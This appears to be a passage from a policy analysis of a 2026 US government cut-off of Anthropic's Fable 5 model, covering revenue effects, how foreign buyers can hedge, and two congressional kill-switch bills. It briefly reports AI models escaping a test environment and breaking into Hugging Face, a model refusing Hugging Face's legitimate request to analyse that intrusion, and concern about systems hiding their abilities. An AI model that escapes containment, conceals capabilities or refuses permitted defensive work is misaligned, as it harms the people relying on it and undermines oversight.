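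Anthropic's total revenue grew quickly throughout the episode. It was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.56 billion in the second, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third. The increase from the second quarter to the third exceeded the company's revenue for all of 2025.

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) gives quarterly growth rates of 132%, 144% and 47% for the first three quarters of the year. The slowdown came right after the order, but the 18-day cut-off fell entirely within the second quarter, when growth was fastest, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the first day of the third. If the order caused the slowdown,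 it did so through customers who stayed away after the service returned.

The company's worldwide revenue does not show whether foreign customers turned away. Roughly a third of its revenue came from abroad in 2025. If the share was a third in the second quarter, foreign customers spent $3.85 billion and American customers spent $7.71 billion. If foreign spending then stopped growing, American spending would have had to grow by 70%, to $13.11 billion, to produce the third-quarter total. If foreign spending fell by half, American spending would have had to grow by 95%. Both rates are well below the company's overall growth in the previous quarter. A mass departure of foreign customers seems unlikely, but these figures do not rule it out.

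The customer counts have a similar weakness. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to 30 September, up from just over 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, which are American companies, and more than 30% of the Global 2000, the world's largest public companies. About 600 of the Global 2000 are American. If those companies were customers at about the same rate as the Fortune 500, roughly 300 large foreign companies were customers too.

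The count covers a full year, so it is weaker evidence of foreign demand since June than a count of only those months would be. A German manufacturer that spent $100,000 by May and cancelled in June would still be on the list in September.

### How Anthropic described the risk

Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that government action might drive customers away, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company cited the June restrictions and said similar actions could happen again. It said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among existing and prospective customers, however they ended. It also said that its dispute with the Pentagon might cost it material revenue.

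Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of them. The passage on June is therefore good evidence that the company thinks another cut-off is possible, but only weak evidence that the last one did it much harm.

The filing also warns of risks that could reduce foreign sales without any loss of trust. Future chip controls could limit where Anthropic and its partners build data centres, and so constrain its expansion abroad. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes further risks that Washington will stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China and that Beijing will restrict access to American models in return. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) notes the commercial risk that customers will choose cheaper or open-source models.

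### Other explanations for the slowdown

Buyers had several commercial reasons to spend less on Claude in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's struggles relative to OpenAI and others mainly to its products. He says users disliked several versions of its Opus model, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI at that time of year.

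If many customers went to OpenAI, they were probably not trying to avoid US government control, because OpenAI is subject to the same export law and had just let the government decide who could use GPT-5.6. Some may have wanted to avoid Anthropic's quarrels with the administration. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an essay published by Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that the order gave OpenAI an advantage by leaving its GPT-5.5 untouched. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that the risk was limited to Anthropic because it was out of favor with the administration.

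Anthropic's revenue also depends on how much computing power it has to sell. Customer demand has consistently exceeded the available compute, according to the filing, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Revenue may therefore barely change even if many foreign customers leave, because others are waiting for the capacity they free up. Slower growth may likewise only mean that new data centres opened late.

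Distillation also makes Anthropic's foreign sales harder to interpret. Foreign developers who copied Claude's abilities paid for at least some of the answers they used, and Anthropic has been trying to shut them out. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the amended filing does not reveal how much revenue came from these developers. If it was substantial, shutting them out would have reduced foreign sales, and in the accounts this would look the same as a drop caused by foreign distrust.

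Kimi K3 gave foreign buyers another possible reason to choose a Chinese model. Moonshot announced it on 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5 returned, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It was the most capable open-weight model yet in cyber tests. A developer in São Paulo who moved to a Chinese model in August may have been worried about another American order, or may simply have wanted a strong model that cost less. Both reasons could also apply, since a good free alternative was more attractive after what happened in June.

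If price and quality drove the change, American developers should have adopted Kimi K3 about as eagerly as foreign ones, and little should have changed before 16 July. If the order drove it, the change should have started in mid-June and been strongest among foreign ministries, banks and hospitals, which have the most to lose from a sudden cut-off. OpenRouter's rise fits price and quality better, because it began long before June and many Americans contributed to it.

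### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that two company-wide revenue figures, about two and a half months apart, cannot isolate the suspension's effect. It adds that three days on sale were too few for customers to come to depend on Fable. A better test would compare foreign customers with American ones, because both groups lost the same models for the same 18 days but foreign customers had much more reason to fear another suspension.

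The numbers in this example and in the table are invented. Spending by each group of Anthropic's customers is set to 100 before the order. By September, American customers are at 160 and foreign customers at 140, so the foreign group is 20 points behind. Foreign spending may already have been growing more slowly before June, so the gap that opened over an equally long period before the order must be subtracted. The same calculation for OpenAI's customers shows how much of the remaining gap is specific to Anthropic.

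| Points by which foreign spending fell behind American spending | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| After the order | 20 | 12 |
| Over an equal period before it | 5 | 3 |
| Difference | 15 | 9 |

In this example, six of Anthropic's 15 points are specific to the company and could come from the cut-off. Both companies lost the other nine, perhaps because foreign buyers lost confidence in all American models after what happened to Anthropic's, or because Kimi K3 appealed to them more than to Americans. Automatically subtracting OpenAI's nine points would remove any broader distrust, which is what the debate is mostly about. The 34 days between the order and Kimi K3's release would help to distinguish between these explanations, because the new model could not have caused a gap that opened before its release.

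To tell whether foreign buyers turned away, researchers would need weekly spending data by country, which only the companies hold. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also have to share records. Because Anthropic was short of computing power, the records should include requests it could not serve. Customers on annual contracts could not leave at once, so their renewal decisions in 2027 will be more informative than their spending in the summer of 2026.

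Even complete billing records would not show which buyers lost trust but kept paying. For example, a bank that decided in June to keep a tested copy of an open-weight model as a backup would still pay for Claude as before. Finding such buyers would require asking customers what they have ready if the service stops and when they decided to prepare it.

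## How can buyers and suppliers reduce the risk of a cut-off?

A buyer can't stop a foreign government from withdrawing a model, but it can limit beforehand how much of its work would stop. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several protections because none works in every case. The cheapest is a contract clause, and the most expensive is a national frontier model.

Suppose a network of eight hospitals in Portugal uses a hosted American model to draft discharge letters, code bills and sort alerts from its security software. The US government orders the model withdrawn, and the developer switches it off at 10 p.m. in Washington, as Anthropic did in June. That is 3 a.m. in Lisbon, so the hospitals have four hours before the day shift arrives.

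### Contracts and access guarantees

The hospitals' contract could require the developer to give notice before withdrawing a model and to help them move to another. Woodward and Rogoyski advise buyers to get such terms where they can. The terms cost little beyond legal fees, and they help when a developer retires an old model. They help very little against a government order, because the developer can't lawfully keep supplying the service. By both sides' accounts, Anthropic had less than a day's warning in June, so it could not have kept a promise of 90 days' notice, and its customers would at best have received a refund.

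Portugal could ask for more than its hospitals can, especially if it negotiated through the European Union. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to seek assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, including published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Europe has leverage because the whole industry needs ASML's chipmaking machines. Such an agreement would not solve the commitment problem, but breaking a promise would have more serious consequences. Even one day's consultation would give the hospitals' technicians time to prepare before the night shift lost its tools.

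### A second supplier

An account with another American developer would have been a good backup in June, because the order named two models from one company. The hospitals could have switched their software to the other developer's model by morning if someone had already tested the same tasks on it.

A wider American order could stop every American service at once, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest having at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, plus an open-weight fallback. China is the obvious second country, but a hospital could use a hosted Chinese model only for work that involves no personal data, because sending patient records to a service run from China would be hard to reconcile with European data-protection law.

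Most of the cost is in testing and maintaining two connections. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that this can look expensive but say that price changes and competition have already pushed many organisations into doing it. Capacity may be the harder problem. If a leading model disappears worldwide, its customers will all turn to the same few competitors at once, and Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve. A hospital that has only an account with a competitor could have to wait, so it may have to pay to reserve capacity.

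### Open weights run at home

The hospitals could keep a downloaded model on their own machines, where no foreign order can switch it off. The cost of the hardware can be estimated from Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. They put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, with a power draw of 130 to 180 megawatts, which is $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3:

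64 × $30,000 to $50,000 ≈ $1.9 million to $3.2 million

64 × 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts ≈ 83 to 115 kilowatts

A small buyer would pay more per chip and need staff who can run the system. That is affordable for a large hospital network but not for a village clinic. The hospitals might not need a model that large, because much routine work, such as sorting security alerts, doesn't require a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would spend from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars on machines to run models for government and critical services. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would add less than $10 million.

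Buyers can keep an open-weight model as a backup. If the switch to it succeeds, the letters it drafts will be somewhat worse, but the security team will still be able to work. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that buyers test the switch regularly and store their own copy of the weights, since a government can close a download site or a cloud service as easily as an API.

The copy will age, since its developer or Beijing may withhold later versions. That matters much less for discharge letters than for security work.

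Weaker safeguards are a more immediate concern. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and it tells customers to set explicit limits. A hospital should therefore let the model draft changes to a patient's record but not enter them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend restricting what such systems can log in to and being able to revoke their permissions. Any organisation can do both without owning a frontier model.

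Weaker safeguards sometimes help people defend against a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A hospital under attack could meet the same refusal.

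### Would Washington restrict Chinese models?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and after Kimi K3's release American officials discussed restricting them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP." According to Just Security, the ideas included an emergency declaration to restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on their use in government systems, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Officials also considered using export controls to restrict what American companies import. They were still weighing restrictions in August, according to material from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

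Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought a large effect was unlikely because Fable 5 went on sale only five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, and it was offline for about half that time. This is a good objection to the charge about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older models.

American companies split over the proposals. A coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the other side that week, although Just Security says OpenAI later signed an industry letter against restrictions. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but favours safety tests for every sufficiently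 capable model and measures against distillation by Chinese companies.

The Just Security article supports the tests but opposes the special treatment. It proposes that every capable model, open or closed, pass an assessment of the risks of cyber attacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before it can be sold in the United States. Companies that believe a rival has stolen their intellectual property could complain to the International Trade Commission, which can already block infringing imports. China would have little basis for objecting to mandatory review in principle, since it makes foreign developers pass its own.

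For a foreign buyer, a neutral test is better than a ban because approval would depend on what a model does, not where it comes from. But the test might still exclude the best open models. Anyone can remove their safeguards, so a strict examiner would have to judge them by their full abilities, and a model good enough to defend a hospital network may also be good enough to attack one. The same problem would apply to American open models.

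A ban or a failed test could stop an American cloud company from running the model for the hospitals, though it would not delete the copy in Lisbon. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a buyer's main model and its fallback could then both depend on decisions in Washington. The hospitals could reduce this risk by using a European data centre and keeping a second open-weight model from an American developer or the French company Mistral.

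### Shared capacity and the European gigafactories

Countries that can't each afford a large data centre can build one together. The European Union calls its planned sites "gigafactories". Woodward and Rogoyski described four or five, with about 100,000 chips each. However, Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was planning seven for about €30 billion. This is roughly €4.3 billion each, in line with the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster.

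If each of the seven European sites has 100,000 chips, they will have 700,000 in total, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone already has about 550,000. Europe's sites would therefore be modest for training frontier models but very large for running existing ones. A single site could run more than 1,500 copies of the 64-chip set-up for Kimi K3.

The Portuguese hospitals could use the pooled capacity the next morning only if the rules gave them priority. A site that sells all its time to start-ups has nothing to spare in an emergency, so governments would need to reserve some capacity for critical services and decide who comes first. European industrial electricity also costs about twice as much as American, and the sites will depend on imported chips. A new American restriction on chips would leave existing machines running but could stop a site from expanding. Pooling therefore protects Europe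 much better against an American cloud company's withdrawal than against an American chip restriction.

### A national frontier model

Training a frontier model at home would protect the hospitals from a foreign order to withdraw it, but no country outside the United States and China is close to doing so on its own. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 but still depends on American chips and accepts American conditions. Britain has excellent researchers and is spending £2 billion to expand public computing, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about five megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

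They cite estimates that a final training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, after growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027 and the growth continues, three yearly generations would cost:

At 2.4-fold growth: 1 + 2.4 + 5.8 = $9.2 billion

At 3.5-fold growth: 1 + 3.5 + 12.3 = $16.8 billion

These totals exclude researchers, failed experiments and power stations. The forecasts may be too high if training keeps getting more efficient, but the leaders would also benefit from cheaper training, and a newcomer would still lack their experience.

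A country could instead train a model that matches last year's best, since a given ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, but it can usually download a comparable one for free. Training its own makes sense if the country distrusts every available set of weights or wants to keep researchers at home, but this is very expensive if it only needs a model for routine tasks such as writing discharge letters.

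A second supplier and a tested local copy give the hospitals most of the available protection for a few million dollars. The June memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, similarly tells American security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a poorly funded country would probably gain more from patching its computers than from training any model, because most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses.

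### Criteria, notice and exemptions

The US government could spare its customers some of this expense. Woodward and Rogoyski ask governments of countries that produce AI models to publish their criteria for restricting access. They also ask these governments to have developers prepare separate access for hospitals, power companies and security agencies in allied countries, so that those users could keep using a model when the public loses access.

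If Anthropic had already had such a list of verified allied hospitals and defenders in June, Lutnick could have exempted them in his first letter, much as he later exempted American institutions. The exemption would not have satisfied an official who feared that the model was unsafe in anyone's hands, but the letter's stated concern was foreign military intelligence.

Notice periods are harder to arrange because warning customers also warns attackers. A government could immediately stop new accounts and the riskiest functions while letting verified customers continue ordinary work for, say, 30 days. The Portuguese hospitals would lose help with security code that night but would still have help with discharge letters during the notice period.

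### Amodei's proposal

In an essay on 10 June, two days before the June order, Dario Amodei asked for a legal power to stop dangerous models. He compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs and called for binding tests by outside experts. He wrote that models that fail should have their release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying policy framework covers biological weapons, major cyber threats, uncontrolled AI behaviour and dangerous automated research (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, 2026). Under the framework, developers would publish their test results and answer to an agency able to act on them (Anthropic, 2026).

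Critics saw a large company asking for rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." Testing costs do fall harder on small firms. Public funding or exemptions for weaker models could ease that burden, but open-weight developers would still have trouble proving that their safeguards will still work once anyone can alter the model.

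Amodei's law might not have kept Fable 5 online, since Amazon's researchers found their bypass despite government reviews before the release. But it would have given both sides a standard for judging how serious the bypass was. It could also have applied to all users alike, so officials would not have needed an export rule based on nationality. The process would be more predictable for a foreign buyer, but the government would also have much firmer legal power to withdraw models than it had in June.

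### Steps short of a shutdown

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants a new agency with fixed leadership terms and protected funding. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), he argues that the June order was based on a competitor's private report that nobody had independently validated. The agency would review models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers run their own tests. If a credible threat appeared later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim before ordering a temporary remedy, and 30 days to publish a full written decision.

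Under an approach set out in a War on the Rocks article, the remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards would call for a patch and monitoring. A model that gives attackers moderate help might stay available to fewer people, with closer logging. A highly dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

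Amazon's chief executive raised the flaw on Thursday 11 June, so the 72-hour check in Rasser's scheme would have ended on Sunday. If the agency had accepted Anthropic's account of the flaw, it would have ordered a patch and Fable 5 would have stayed online. Officials would have argued that Mythos-level abilities behind a broken safeguard belonged in the third group. The scheme would not have settled that disagreement in advance, but someone other than Anthropic or the officials would have decided it in writing.

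Rasser also wants allies to recognise the American reviews and eventually share test standards. That would give Portugal some insight into the process, but no veto. The agency would need far more money than CAISI, its likely core, has now. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. One estimate is that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year.

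Adam Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress is less detailed. It would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote of Congress to overturn the decision. These conditions would apply whichever legal power the government used, so officials could not avoid them by returning to export law, as they might with a new agency. In June, disclosure would have helped most because it would have forced Lutnick to explain the threat, while courts and Congress would have struggled to act within 18 days.

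### The two bills in Congress

House members introduced two bipartisan bills in July 2026 that would create emergency powers over AI models. Details of the first come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and most details of the second come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). FindLaw describes the second bill's triggers.

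| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Who can give the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Department |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million of training compute, and at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
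| Triggers | Imminent risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Include ten or more deaths, over $100 million in damage, or a system hiding its abilities |
| Highest daily penalty for defying an order | $10 million | $20 million |

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has the better procedure. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, then state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Orders can be limited to particular uses or groups of users instead of requiring a full shutdown.

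Nevertheless, the bill might have changed little in June. The Secretary can skip the notice if the danger is too imminent. Until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it, and the June episode lasted 18 days. The bill also lets an order apply to "categories of persons", which could again mean foreigners, and its emergency section has no exemption for allies. The bill gives the developer, but not its customers, the right to ask for a hearing. The hospitals would therefore depend on the developer's willingness to contest the order, and in June Anthropic chose to negotiate.

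One clause addresses the use of export law by making the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different reason. Fable 5 also might not have counted as a frontier model, because many of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill's new Under Secretary could raise that threshold by rule, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

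The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or stop their systems. Its sponsors cite the June order, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and the Hugging Face intrusion (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill fits both cases poorly. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it could meet the bill's threshold of $500 million in revenue the previous year only if regulators counted earlier Claude models as the same system. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a structured test, which the bill excludes.

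The option of a slowdown could help the hospitals, since a slow model can still write letters overnight. But the bill would let a second American department interrupt their service. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that this worries business customers.

Neither bill had become law by late November. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter rules, but had not released its text.

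Any bill that has not passed by January will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that is achievable but notes that President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, or about 11 and 31 Republicans. Wiblin sees signs that provisions on kill switches could attract that much support, and supporters could also attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.
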